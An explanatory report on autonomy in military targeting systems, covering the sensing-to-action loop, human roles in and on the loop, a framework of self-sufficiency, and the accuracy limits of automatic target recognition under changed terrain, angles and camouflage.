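# Operational autonomy in targeting systems: self-sufficiency, self-direction and degree

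## Targeting and the loop from sensing to action

Targeting is the military work of choosing what to attack and what to attack it with. A targeting system consists of the sensors, software, weapon and people that together find, identify, select and strike targets. People used to do almost all of this work, but machines now do a growing part of it, from picking vehicles out of drone video to steering a munition over the last stretch of its flight. Soldiers, engineers and lawyers call a system more or less autonomous depending on how much the machine does alone, though they often mean different things by "autonomous".

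TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes how a small drone flew over a snow-covered test range in Sweden in January 2026 and bombed an armoured engineering vehicle. The drone came from a BAE Systems Bofors programme for cheap loitering munitions, weapons that circle over an area until a target appears. The Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied the onboard software. People had drawn the drone's map and set the mission's limits, and someone pressed a button to start it. Nobody intervened after that, although a pilot stood by with a working link.

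The drone first detected several objects on the ground. A person could have done that by watching the drone's video or using binoculars. The software then worked out what the objects were and where they stood, which in another unit would be a job for an image analyst with a map. It ranked the engineering vehicle as the most valuable. A pilot or a commander could have made that choice, and on present battlefields one of them usually does. Then the drone flew to the vehicle and released an explosive, as a pilot might have done by remote control.

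The remaining step is to check whether the explosive hit the vehicle and whether the vehicle can still drive. The same drone could do this with another pass, a second drone could do it, or a soldier could walk over to the vehicle and look at it. TechRadar gives no detail on this step, and BAE Systems Bofors left the strike out of its own release about the event, so the flight is better evidence of what the drone attempted than of how well it succeeded.

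### Four stages and a return

The sequence from sensing to action is usually divided into four stages, which come from research on automation in general. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They distinguished acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing an action, or sensing, analysis, decision and action for short.

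Sensing converts light, heat, sound or a radar echo into numbers. A camera, for example, produces a grid of brightness values in which no vehicle has yet been identified. Analysis compares those numbers with stored patterns and other data to identify an object, such as an armoured engineering vehicle, and its position, preferably with some indication of how likely the identification is to be wrong. In the decision stage, a person or program weighs the possible responses to one or more identified objects and chooses a course, such as attacking one of them, holding fire or looking again. Action uses machinery to carry out that choice and produce an effect on the world.

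Sandia National Laboratories' *What is Autonomy?* divides the sequence more coarsely into three steps, sense, think and act, and puts perceiving, orienting and deciding together under "think". This matters little for many robots, but for a weapon it merges the question of what an object is with the question of whether to attack it. A system can get either one right and the other wrong. A program may correctly identify an ambulance and then select it for attack, in which case it needs a better rule. Or it may mistake a tractor for a tank and apply a sound rule about tanks to it, in which case it needs better recognition.

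Feedback makes the sequence a loop. The action changes the world, the sensors register the change, and the next round of analysis begins from different data. If the engineering vehicle is still moving after the explosion, the next decision may be to attack again. Feedback also occurs on a much smaller scale before the explosion, when each new image can be used to correct a drone's steering as it closes on a moving vehicle.

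*Understanding “the Loop”* (Marra and McNeil, 2013) describes an imaginary robot that meets a boulder on a road. Its program tells it to turn left, go forward five feet, turn right and check the road again, repeating this until the way is clear. The robot can get round the boulder without any representation of its shape because it senses again after every move. The example also shows how errors in sensing carry through to action. If none of the robot's sensors can detect a boulder, the later stages cannot stop it from driving into one, however sophisticated they are.

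In practice machines tend to take over one or two stages at a time. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) summarises a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. An acoustic network called Zvook handles sensing and some analysis. It picks up the sound of drones at up to 4.8 kilometres and passes a result to the command system within 12 seconds. Other software recognises tanks and artillery in images. A third kind steers a drone over the last part of its flight after a pilot has chosen the target, which according to the study has raised hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. None of the deployed systems ran the whole way from identifying a target to striking it, though the Swedish drone did so on a test range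 with the pilot's link intact.

### Boyd's loop and the military sequence

Military writers mostly use other terms for the same subject. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and strategist, wanted to explain why American pilots beat Soviet-built jets in the Korean War. As Marra and McNeil retell it, he concluded that the advantage lay with the pilot who decided faster and more accurately, and who could disrupt his opponent's decisions. He divided decision-making into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a sequence known as the OODA loop. People who argue about whether a human being is "in the loop" generally mean this one.

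Armed forces also follow a six-step sequence for carrying out a strike. They detect something that may be a target (find), establish what and where it is (fix), and follow it as it moves (track). They then choose the weapon and get approval (target), apply force (engage), and check the result (assess).

| Stage | Boyd's loop | Military sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Observe | Find, track |
| Analysis | Orient | Find, fix, track |
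| Decision | Decide | Target |
| Action | Act | Engage |
| Sensing and analysis in the next cycle | Observe and orient again | Assess |

Entries in the right-hand column repeat because the columns match poorly. Finding a possible target already takes some analysis, since a sensor on its own returns only data. Tracking means repeating sensing and analysis for as long as the target moves, so it isn't a single step that follows fixing. Assessment comes last in the military sequence, but for the sensors and analysts it starts another cycle.

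Boyd's loop matches the four-stage model less closely than it first appears. His "orient" is broader than analysis as defined above, because it includes a pilot's training, culture and past experience. His fuller diagram also has an arrow running straight from orienting to acting, for practised responses that skip any explicit decision. Boyd was describing a contest between two minds, each trying to disrupt the other, while the four-stage model describes one system doing its work. Parasuraman and colleagues called their own model a gross oversimplification, partly because the stages overlap in time. The model is useful here for asking the same question at each of the four stages, but it is a poor guide to how a system's parts connect.

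### What happens before the loop starts

A larger problem with all of these schemes is that they begin when someone or something starts looking for a target. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argues that most of targeting has happened by then. A legal scholar who attended targeting courses and war games and spoke with more than fifty military practitioners, she describes NATO doctrine's six-phase targeting process.

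Before the first phase, the alliance's political council decides that military intervention is necessary and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or ballistic missiles. In phase one, a commander turns the political aims into military tasks. In phase two, staff develop the targets by studying how the enemy's systems are connected, checking the intelligence, and testing each candidate against the commander's objectives and the law of armed conflict. They then produce a list in order of priority. Phase three involves matching weapons to targets and estimating the harm to civilians. In phase four, the commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to units. A unit goes through find, fix, track, target, engage and assess only in phase five, after more planning. In phase six, the results are evaluated and fed back into phase one.

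The quick loop from sensing to action therefore sits inside a slower one. Studying an enemy system alone can take many months, and some of the choices made during that study cannot be corrected later. Ekelhof's example is an oil refinery. Bombing the wrong part of it could start a large fire, endanger people living nearby and permanently ruin the plant, even if a drone hit its assigned coordinates to the centimetre.

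The bombing of a girls' primary school in the Iranian city of Minab may be a real case of an error from the slow loop. *How AI is reshaping modern warfare* (Singh, 2026) relays a Financial Times report in which a former senior American defence official said that the school may have been on military target lists for years, and that someone should have flagged it before the strike. The claim comes second-hand from one unnamed official, and it remains unclear whether AI tools played any part. But if the mistake was already on the list, the sensing, analysis and action on the day could all have gone to plan.

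Ekelhof concludes that target selection does not happen in a single moment at the weapon, and that the debate on autonomous weapons focuses too narrowly on phase five. This seems right for planned attacks but applies less well to self-defence, which she deliberately leaves out of her analysis. When a missile is approaching a ship, there is no time to draw up a target list. The American Phalanx gun and Patriot missile battery can search, detect, evaluate, track, fire and check for a kill by themselves. Once the people in charge have configured such a system and switched it on, this quick loop is nearly the whole targeting process.

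Software has also moved into the slow loop. According to Singh, the Maven Smart System, a data platform that Palantir supplies to the American military, helps to identify possible targets, rank them, recommend weapons and evaluate strikes. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional case that the monitoring group Airwars built with the AI Now Institute, follows an army whose algorithms scan satellite images of a town and flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month. The sites become potential targets well before any weapon is in the air. A satellite collects the images, a program in a distant building analyses them, and the strike comes later by other means. Because a targeting system may be spread over half a continent, an assessment of its autonomy has to look beyond the weapon.

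### In, on and outside the loop

The human role is commonly described by the person's position relative to the loop. A person is in the loop if the machine stops and waits for them to do or approve something. A person is on the loop if the machine carries on without waiting while they watch and can stop it, which makes it a supervised system. A person is out of the loop if the machine carries on and nobody can intervene.

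The labels "in", "on" and "outside" the loop are less exact than they sound. Saying that a human is in the loop does not specify at which stage. With one drone, a pilot studies the video, recognises a tank and marks it, and the drone steers itself to the target. With another, software searches the area, identifies a tank and shows it on a screen, and an operator who has seen nothing else presses "approve". Both have a person in the loop, but the pilot did the analysis and made the decision, while the operator supplied only the last part of a decision based entirely on the machine's analysis. Marra and McNeil complain that people in the debate use these labels without defining them. They also note that a machine may need little help with observing and orienting yet depend on people for deciding and acting.

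The labels can also change even if the machine stays the same. The Swedish drone's pilot was on the loop, with a continuous connection, and could take over. If the connection is jammed, the pilot is outside the loop, although the software and the mission haven't changed.

Timing also makes it unclear whether a human is in the loop. Ekelhof mentions aircraft electronics that release flares and strips of metal foil as soon as they detect jamming. The crew only flicks a "consent" switch at the start of the mission. One could describe the crew as in the loop, because nothing happens without their consent, or outside it, because they consented before the electronics detected any jamming. There are also two loops, one slow and one quick. A commander who approved a target list last week took part in the slow loop, even if people do very little in the quick one today. A government could therefore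 truthfully say that humans were in the loop for almost any planned strike, but its listeners would learn very little from that.

### Which kind of autonomy

The word "autonomy" carries associations from philosophy, and Marra and McNeil collect several of its senses. In the tradition of Immanuel Kant, autonomous people submit to laws they have made for themselves. For John Rawls, they act from principles they would accept as free and equal rational beings. For Gerald Dworkin, autonomy is a capacity to reflect critically on one's own desires. All of these are accounts of self-government by persons who can have reasons and answer for what they do.

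The Swedish drone ranked an engineering vehicle above the other objects it had detected, but it did not adopt that ranking as a principle and could not evaluate whether the ranking was a good one. Engineers who call such a machine autonomous usually mean that it depends little on people while it runs through the loop. However, some of the engineering definitions that Marra and McNeil quote include volition, intent and a machine's "own goals", which belong to the philosophical sense of autonomy. Measuring a machine's dependence on people doesn't require that sense, since one can count how often an operator has to step in without deciding whether the machine wants anything.

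Operational autonomy is a machine's ability and freedom to carry out tasks on its own. It does not imply will, understanding or moral responsibility, and it is narrower than the official definitions of autonomous weapons, which states write for legal and political purposes. The ability is self-sufficiency, or how far a system can perform each stage of the loop to the required standard, in stated conditions and without outside help. The freedom is self-direction, or how far people let the system decide what to apply force against, where and when.

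## What self-sufficiency means

A machine is self-sufficient for a task if it can perform that task to a given standard, under given operating conditions, without outside help. For a targeting system, the task is usually one stage of the targeting loop, such as analysis, though it can be the whole loop. The operating conditions include terrain, weather, clutter, jamming and whatever the enemy does to avoid a strike.

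This report follows Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), who use "self-sufficiency" in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* for the capability to take care of oneself, as when the French call a person who can live independently *autonome*. Molina (2020), in *What is an intelligent system?*, defines it more precisely. An agent is autonomous with respect to a task if it can turn a request for that task into actions that fulfil it, without the user intervening. Molina also includes a threshold of sufficient performance and the range of situations in which the system stays above it. The definition used here is stricter in one respect, because it counts help from another machine as outside help too.

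A hypothetical example shows why all four terms are needed. A small drone carries software that tells tanks from lorries in daylight over open snow, and it identifies nine out of ten vehicles correctly without help. If the standard is nine out of ten, the drone is self-sufficient for this task.

With a cheaper camera, the drone is a different system even though its software is unchanged, and it may get only six in ten right. With the original camera, it may do no better than chance at telling enemy tanks from friendly ones of the same model. If the task is again to tell tanks from lorries but the standard rises to ninety-nine in a hundred, the drone performs exactly as it did at the start but now falls short. Under the old standard, it may still miss most vehicles in a summer forest where crews have hung netting over them. A claim that the drone is self-sufficient therefore can't be assessed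 unless it specifies the system, the task, the standard and the environment.

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, argue that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the function. A driverless car may get from one place to another by itself, but a person still chooses the destination. Conditions also matter, as Schraagen (2024) shows with the same kind of car. Most testing has taken place in sunny California and Arizona, and Schraagen describes cars braking hard for pigeons on the road and causing rear-end collisions. The car detects the pigeon well enough but lacks the human driver's knowledge that pigeons usually get out of the way, so the change of conditions affects analysis more than sensing.

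### The thermostat and the Navy SEAL

Bradshaw and his co-authors think "autonomous system" is, strictly speaking, a misnomer, because no machine or person can perform competently in every task and situation. But even a very simple machine can seem autonomous if its task and surroundings are narrow enough. A thermostat keeps a house at the right temperature by itself until it goes out of calibration, but it wasn't designed to work outdoors in Antarctica.

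Bradshaw and colleagues use a Navy SEAL, a member of the American navy's special forces, as their human example. A SEAL on a mission relies on his team for things that no single person can do, and the team relies on the wider Navy mission and on other units nearby, even though people usually think of him as highly autonomous. They also quote the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon and wrote in a 2012 report that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers or sailors.

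Every machine is self-sufficient in some conditions but not in all, so a claim of self-sufficiency needs to state the task, the conditions and how often the machine succeeds. Watches are rated in a similar way. No watch keeps water out at every depth, but a diver can rely on the definite limit in "waterproof to 50 metres". "Self-sufficient at telling tanks from lorries, nine times in ten, in daylight over open snow" is also definite, and a test could prove it false.

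Because self-sufficiency is relative, we can't always say which of two machines has more of it. Suppose one recognises vehicles at night but not in rain, and another does so in rain but not at night. Neither is more self-sufficient overall until someone decides how much rain and darkness matter.

The thermostat and the SEAL also support somewhat different conclusions. The thermostat fails in Antarctica because the conditions have changed. The SEAL can do his own part of a raid but not the whole raid, because the task is too big for him. His reliance on the Navy for a mission seems different again, and has more to do with who directs him than with what he can do.

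A more serious worry in the same article is that machines mostly work within fixed tasks and goals. Software may perform very well in the conditions its designer anticipated and then fail badly when the context changes. In war, the enemy has a strong reason to cause a change that no tester thought of. A list of operating conditions is therefore never complete, and the reliability of a claim to self-sufficiency depends on how well its list covers the conditions the system will meet.

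### The landmine and the standard of performance

An anti-personnel landmine needs no help once someone has armed it. *RELand* (2023), which presents software for estimating where mines lie, describes these mines as exploding by proximity or contact. In a simple pressure mine, the plate senses weight, and the only analysis is whether that weight exceeds a threshold. The designer chose the response in advance, and the action is the explosion.

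Alwardt and Krüger (2016), in *Autonomy of Weapon Systems*, rated four weapons on separate scales for human control and "system intelligence" (sensing and information processing). The mine got the extreme score for lack of human control, but the lowest of seven scores for intelligence. The Phalanx gun, which a person supervises, got four out of seven for intelligence. These scores are illustrative estimates, but they show that a definition based only on the absence of help would be badly wrong. It would rank the mine, which can't tell a soldier from a child, above the Phalanx, which can track an incoming missile.

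The standard of performance prevents this if it covers the right things. A well-made mine meets the standard of exploding whenever someone steps on the plate, but whether it attacks soldiers and spares everyone else depends on who walks there. If nine farmers used a path for every soldier, nine in ten explosions would hit the wrong person. A standard for a weapon therefore has to cover wrongful attacks as well as successful ones, because a mine that also hits farmers can still hit every soldier who steps on it.

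Whether a mine counts as self-sufficient depends on the standard chosen, and a manufacturer and a mine-clearance worker would probably choose different ones. The definition can't settle their disagreement, but to apply it they have to state what the mine is supposed to be sufficient for. They may then find that they agree about how the mine works.

People can also make a mine discriminate better without changing it. If they lay it inside a fenced strip that only soldiers enter, nearly every explosion will hit a soldier. The people who built the fence, not the mine, have separated soldiers from everyone else, so the result holds only while the fence is sound.

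### Outside help, and outside what

What counts as outside help depends on where the system ends. NIST's *Weapons System*, a glossary entry drawn from the American military's dictionary, includes in a weapons system all the equipment, services and personnel "required for self-sufficiency". By that definition every complete weapons system is self-sufficient, because anything it needs is part of it. Williams and Scharre, in *Autonomous Systems*, a volume for NATO, distinguish platforms from systems for a similar reason. A Predator drone is a platform with nobody aboard, but the system it belongs to includes an operator and a large ground crew.

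A targeting system also includes people, so an operator's help comes from inside it. To rate the machine's ability, one therefore has to draw a boundary around the machine, or around a group of machines, and count whatever crosses it as help. A bearing sent by a ground radar is outside help if one rates a drone alone, but internal if one rates the drone, the radar and the link between them as one unit. The dependence remains with the wider boundary, but it appears under operating conditions, because the unit performs worse if an enemy jams the link.

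A rough test of whether a machine needs a particular kind of help is to remove that help at launch or activation and see whether the machine still meets the standard. The table applies this test to a single weapon, from that moment to the end of the engagement.

| Kind of help | Does it count against self-sufficiency? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operator input | Yes, at the stage where the operator does some of the work | A pilot who recognises the tank has done the analysis |
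| Data link | Only if the machine needs what comes over it | A link that merely sends video home gives no help |
| Satellite navigation | Yes, at any stage that relies on it | People run the satellites, and an enemy can jam the signal during the flight |
| Cueing from other sensors | Yes, in sensing | Another sensor has done part of the search |
| Preloaded signature library | Usually not | The machine still has to match what it senses to the library |
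| Maintenance | No | The work is over before the engagement starts |

Operator input does not always reduce a system's self-sufficiency. If a drone has correctly identified a tank and needs only an operator's permission to attack, the operator has added nothing to the drone's ability. The need for permission limits the drone's freedom, which is a matter of self-direction. Help that is merely available, as it was from the pilot on the Swedish test range, does not reduce self-sufficiency either.

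Whether satellite navigation counts as outside help is more debatable. A camera relies on daylight, which also comes from outside the system but is not normally counted as help. Satellite signals differ because people produce them to guide receivers, and those people or an enemy can cut them off during a flight. Treating the signal as an operating condition, and calling the system "self-sufficient where satellite signals are available", would be nearly as good as counting it as help, because the description would still state the dependence.

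Whether a self-sufficient machine must maintain itself depends on how long its task lasts. A machine that must run unattended for a year would need to keep itself in repair, so the thermostat's calibration becomes a problem. A two-minute engagement leaves no time for repairs. But a broken machine isn't self-sufficient, however well designed it is. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) instead include "if properly functioning" in their definition, so that a faulty weapon doesn't escape regulation. That makes sense for a legal category, which sorts weapons by design, but self-sufficiency concerns what a machine can actually do.

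### Help given before launch

The test above excludes everything that people do before the machine starts, as does much of the literature. The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers only what the weapon does "once activated", and Lundgren and Wood exclude only "contemporaneous human input". *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) attributes to the Department of Defense the view that autonomy means executing a pre-planned mission and reacting to uncertainties without external control. Excluding earlier work is reasonable because people design, build and program every machine. If all of that counted as help, no machine would have any self-sufficiency, and a trained soldier would have very little.

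A cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates carries out little more than the last stage of the targeting loop, because people have already found the building, worked out what it was and chosen to attack it. But if we ignore all help given before launch, the missile seems to complete the whole loop by itself. At the other extreme, Alwardt and Krüger's scale puts actions that people have hard-coded in advance on the same level as remote control, so the cruise missile gets the score for total human control. Their scale rates control rather than ability, but the same reasoning applies to ability, because the missile didn't do the work that people did before launch.

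A better test is whether the earlier help equipped the machine to do a stage or did the stage for it. A signature library, a stored set of the radar signals, heat patterns or shapes that identify types of object, equips the machine for analysis. After launch, the machine still has to compare the library with whatever it meets, and it can get the comparison wrong. If the machine is given coordinates instead, the sensing, analysis and decision have already been done for one particular target. If that target is a vehicle that has since driven away, the missile will hit the place where the vehicle used to be.

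The drone in Sweden could find a target without choosing one because it had a map that people had drawn. People have usually done more of the work beforehand with a fire-and-forget munition. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) describes munitions that can complete an attack by themselves after a person fires them. If the person has already picked out a tank, the munition needs some sensing and analysis to track it and steer, but it doesn't have to find or choose one.

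This distinction isn't sharp. Adding a library entry for "radar of this type" equips the machine. If the entry is instead a photograph of one particular lorry, showing its dents and number plate, whoever adds it comes close to choosing the target, though the machine still has to find it. Libraries also go out of date. If the enemy changes its radar signals every week, a weapon that is self-sufficient on Monday may be nearly useless a week later, without anyone having altered it. In that case, the stated conditions should include the library's age.

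### Endurance, movement, intelligence and learning

People often treat endurance as a sign of self-sufficiency. A definition by the roboticist George Bekey, which Alwardt and Krüger quote, requires a machine to operate without external control "for extended periods of time" in at least some areas of operation. Arkin (2016), in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, instead lists longer endurance among the advantages that autonomous systems bring to armed forces. Arkin's treatment seems better for targeting, because duration matters only if the task itself is long. A missile may need no help during a twenty-second flight, while a drone can stay up all day with a pilot doing most of the work.

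Mobility is also separate from targeting. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats autonomy for each under different headings. The glossary of the American Defense Acquisition University (DAU, 2021) describes "smart" munitions as having a self-contained ability to search for, detect, acquire and engage targets. Guns, rockets, missiles or aircraft carry these munitions to the target area, but once there the munitions may need no help with targeting. A driverless supply lorry would have autonomy for mobility but not for targeting.

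Self-sufficiency is easy to confuse with intelligence and complexity, because a machine may need both to do a hard task without help. Simple machines can still do easy tasks alone. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a toaster and a mine use very simple mechanical switches, and both run without a person once activated. They treat a machine's complexity as independent of its relationship to a human controller. A more complex machine may even need more help, if it attempts a difficult task and an operator has to correct it.

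For Molina, learning means getting better at a class of tasks with experience. An ordinary thermostat keeps a room warm without ever improving. One that adjusts to the household's habits may do it better, but only the resulting performance counts towards self-sufficiency. For weapons, there is also a practical reason to distinguish learning from self-sufficiency. A system that alters its own program in the field might no longer perform as it did in earlier trials, and Lundgren and Wood argue that such a system almost certainly couldn't pass the tests that weapons have to undergo.

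### From the stages to the whole loop

A machine can do well at every stage and noticeably worse over the whole loop. Take a drone whose unaided success rates, which are invented, are 0.95 in sensing, 0.90 in analysis, 0.95 in decision and 0.98 in action. Suppose that one run through the loop succeeds only if all four stages do, and that the errors are independent, meaning that failure at one stage makes failure at another neither more nor less likely. The rate for the whole loop is then

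0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.80.

The drone fails in about one attempt in five, although no single stage fails more than one time in ten. If the standard were 0.90, the drone would be self-sufficient at each stage but not for the loop as a whole. An operator who checked the identifications and raised the success rate of the analysis stage to 0.99 would bring the total to about 0.88, but that rate would depend on the operator's help.

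If the errors aren't independent, the same four rates allow any overall success rate between 0.78 and 0.90. The rate is 0.78 if no two failures occur in the same attempt, because 5, 10, 5 and 2 failures then add up to 22 failed attempts in a hundred. It is 0.90 if the other failures occur only in attempts where analysis also fails, because then only ten attempts fail.

Errors that occur together therefore tend to raise the average success rate, but they also concentrate failures in particular conditions. Suppose that one attempt in five takes place in fog. Sensing and analysis never fail in clear air, but their success rates drop to 0.75 and 0.50 in fog. The averages for those two stages are still 0.95 and 0.90. If decision and action are unaffected and errors are independent within each kind of weather, the overall success rate is about 0.81, almost the same as before, but it is about 0.93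 in clear air and 0.35 in fog. A commander who knew only the average would greatly overestimate the drone's chance of success in fog.

Multiplying the four rates gives the right total, whether or not the errors are independent, if testers measured each stage in the conditions of use and only on attempts in which the earlier stages had succeeded. If they tested the analysis software on sharp, well-centred pictures but the drone's camera supplies blurred ones, the software's rate of 0.90 is too high and the true total may be well below 0.78.

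The loop also lets the drone try again after a miss. Two independent attempts, each with a 0.80 probability of success, would succeed at least once 96% of the time. But if the first attempt failed because the signature library has no entry for that vehicle, the second will fail for the same reason.

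## Self-sufficiency in sensing and analysis

Automatic target recognition software finds objects in sensor data and determines what they are. According to SIPRI, such software has existed since the 1970s, but in 2017 its performance still fell quickly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of work on radar images, divides the task into detection and classification. Dividing it more finely, into six steps, makes it easier to see where a machine might need help.

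Suppose a drone's infrared camera points at a field with a tank in it. The signal is a grid of numbers, each measuring the heat that reaches one point of the camera's detector. Producing this grid is the sensing stage, and the remaining steps are analysis. If the tank is so far away that it covers only four points, no program can recover the shape of its turret from the grid.

Detection means picking out patches of the grid that differ from their surroundings. A common method compares each point with its neighbours. If the nearby grass averages 40 and rarely goes above 60, a tank with a value of 95 stands out and the program marks it. Among sun-warmed rocks with values around 90, the same tank would hardly stand out.

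Tracking joins the marks in successive images into a path, so it cannot be done with a single satellite picture. The program predicts where the object should appear next and attaches the nearest new mark to the path. Several views of an object give more evidence than one. However, the program may confuse two vehicles that pass close together and transfer a correct label to the wrong vehicle.

Classification assigns the object to a broad category, such as tank or lorry. Identification narrows this down to a model, such as a T-90 or a Leopard 2, and sometimes to one side's vehicles or to one particular vehicle. Researchers don't use the two words consistently, and those who work on radar images often call both steps classification.

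Finally, the program gives its label a confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1. In many programs the scores for all the categories must add up to 1, so a combine harvester gets a military label if the list contains only military vehicles. A score of 0.9 can safely be read as a nine-in-ten chance of being right only if someone has checked the scores against known objects, in conditions like those of use, and found that about nine in ten labels with that score were correct.

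### Stored signatures and training images

A system can recognise an object by matching it against a stored signature of its radar emissions, sound or heat.

Radar emissions suit this method well because few other things produce the same pattern of pulse frequency, length and interval. Somebody first has to record the enemy radar's emissions and identify its type. Matching can then be very selective, but it fails if the crew switches the radar off or uses a mode that nobody has recorded.

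Acoustic matching uses the sound of an engine or rotor, as with the Zvook network in Ukraine. It needs recordings made at different speeds and distances, and in wind and traffic. Infrared matching uses the pattern of hot and cool areas on a vehicle. That pattern depends on how long the engine has been running and whether the sun has warmed the armour, so one reference entry per vehicle is rarely enough.

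To train an image recognition system, people collect and label pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the many internal numbers of a neural network until its outputs agree with the labels. People do not have to specify that a tank has a turret. But because they do not specify which features the network should use, it may rely on something other than the tank.

Collecting and labelling training images can take a lot of work. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, made at China's National University of Defense Technology. Eight people spent six months gathering the images, and fourteen labellers and two inspectors spent about four months on the labels. A small collection can be enough to adapt a network that others have already trained on general pictures. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image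 editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) adapted such a network to 15 types of military vehicle with 24 photographs of each. However, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) warns that networks trained on civilian pictures may do poorly in military use.

The two methods also differ in how an enemy can deceive them. A decoy against signature matching has to reproduce the features that the program measures. A cheap transmitter can imitate a radar, and a heater inside an inflatable tank can imitate a warm engine. With a trained network, the enemy may not know which features matter, and the network's owner may not know either.

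Training pictures, like a signature library, equip the machine for analysis and so don't count as outside help.

### The type of an object and its status

A recognition program outputs a type, such as "tank". Whether soldiers may attack that tank also depends on its status. The law of armed conflict forbids attacking people who have clearly shown that they are surrendering. If a tank's crew climbs out with raised hands, the correct label is still "tank". The label is also correct for a burnt-out wreck, or for a tank that friendly troops captured an hour ago.

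Better recognition can't solve this problem. Suppose that a program meets 100 tanks and labels them all correctly, and that the crews of four of them are surrendering. A weapon that attacked everything labeled "tank" would attack all four crews. Reducing recognition errors wouldn't prevent those attacks, because none of them would result from a recognition error.

The tests have the same gap. Stein and colleagues used 15 labels and Liu and colleagues used 40, all of them types of vehicle. A program is scored as correct if it identifies the type of vehicle in a picture, regardless of what the crew is doing.

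Engineers could add a label for surrender, and some signs of it are visible, such as a white cloth or open hatches. But a person covers far fewer pixels than a tank does, so a camera good enough to recognise the tank may not show the crew's hands. Real examples of surrender are rare, so it is hard to train or test a network to recognise it. The meaning of a gesture also depends on what happened before it, and some evidence, such as a radio message or a local ceasefire, never appears in the image.

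Some questions about a target's status are easier than others. A cold engine suggests that a vehicle has been abandoned, and a radar that is transmitting is at least in use. Machines may well become self-sufficient at parts of judging status, but their success rate at telling tanks from lorries is not evidence of how well they can do any of those parts.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Even when identifying type alone, software with a good success rate can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose that a drone surveys 10,000 objects, of which 50 are targets. Its software detects 90 percent of the targets and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of the other objects. It finds 45 targets and raises 199 false alarms, so only 45 of its 244 alerts, or about 18 percent, are correct.

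In general, if *p* is the proportion of objects that are targets, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are correct = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Here *p* is 0.005, and this low value is the main reason most of the alerts are false. If half of the 10,000 objects were targets, as might be the case in an enemy tank park, the same software would give 4,500 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so about 98 percent of its alerts would be right.

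An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher confidence score before the software raises an alert, but this also discards real targets with low scores. The figures below are also invented, but the pattern is general.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Targets found | Targets missed | False alerts | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 98% | 10% | 49 | 1 | 995 | 5% |
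| Medium | 90% | 2% | 45 | 5 | 199 | 18% |
| Strict | 70% | 0.2% | 35 | 15 | 20 | 64% |
| Very strict | 40% | 0.02% | 20 | 30 | 2 | 91% |

The best row depends on the purpose. A ship's crew under missile attack might accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, while a commander looking for lorries near a town should accept many misses. The threshold therefore depends partly on a judgement about which mistakes are worse, and the software can't derive that judgement from the images.

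A second sensor can raise the share of correct alerts without a stricter threshold. If it has the same medium rates and checks each of the 244 alerts, about 40 correct alerts and 4 false ones remain, so roughly 91 percent are correct. This assumes that the two sensors make independent errors, but a bus under camouflage netting might cause a false alert from both.

The example also shows how software can be very useful to an analyst and still be far from self-sufficient. With the medium threshold, an analyst has to look at 244 objects instead of 10,000 and can throw out the false alerts. A weapon that attacked on every alert would hit the wrong object about four times in five. Analysts contribute nothing, however, if they approve alerts within seconds without really looking.

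Published accuracy figures are seldom enough to predict how well a program would do in such a search. Every picture in the collection that Liu and colleagues built for classification contains one vehicle, so even a high score on it doesn't measure how often a network would mistake a shed or a rock for a truck.

### New ground, new angles and camouflage

For more than 25 years, researchers tested recognition in radar images mainly on MSTAR, an American collection with ten types of military vehicle. Neural networks now score about 99 percent on it, but most of its public images come from a single grassy location. Liu and colleagues flew a radar over five kinds of scenery and tested ten classification programs on a task where guessing would be right 2.5 percent of the time, changing one condition at a time between training and test.

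| What changed | Training images | Test images | Best accuracy of any program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Random 70% of all images | The other 30% | 96.4% |
| Terrain | Sandstone and bare soil | City, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Downward angle of the radar | 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% |
| Side from which the radar views the vehicle | A 60° arc | The other 300° | 29.0% |
| Radar frequency band | X band | Ku band | 89.2% |

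The best results come from different programs, so comparing them understates how much any one program's performance fell. The program that scored 96.4 percent in familiar conditions scored only 19.5 percent on new terrain. The tests with changed conditions also used fewer training images, which probably explains part of the drop. Changing the sensor reduced performance surprisingly little, but switching between two radar bands is a much smaller change than switching from a camera to a radar.

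The networks may have learned the ground as well as the vehicles, which could explain the terrain result. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this by blanking out the vehicle in each image. A network trained and tested on the altered images named the missing vehicle correctly in 73.3 percent of the MSTAR images, where guessing would give 10 percent. On the images from Liu and colleagues, it was correct 63.3 percent of the time.

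Shaya's network scored 96.8 percent on held-out images from familiar terrain but 22.8 percent on new terrain. Blanking out the background raised the score on new terrain to 30.8 percent. That recovers only 8 of the 74 lost points, so the background can't account for the whole drop. Liu and colleagues point out that buildings and trees also hide parts of a vehicle and add their own echoes to its image.

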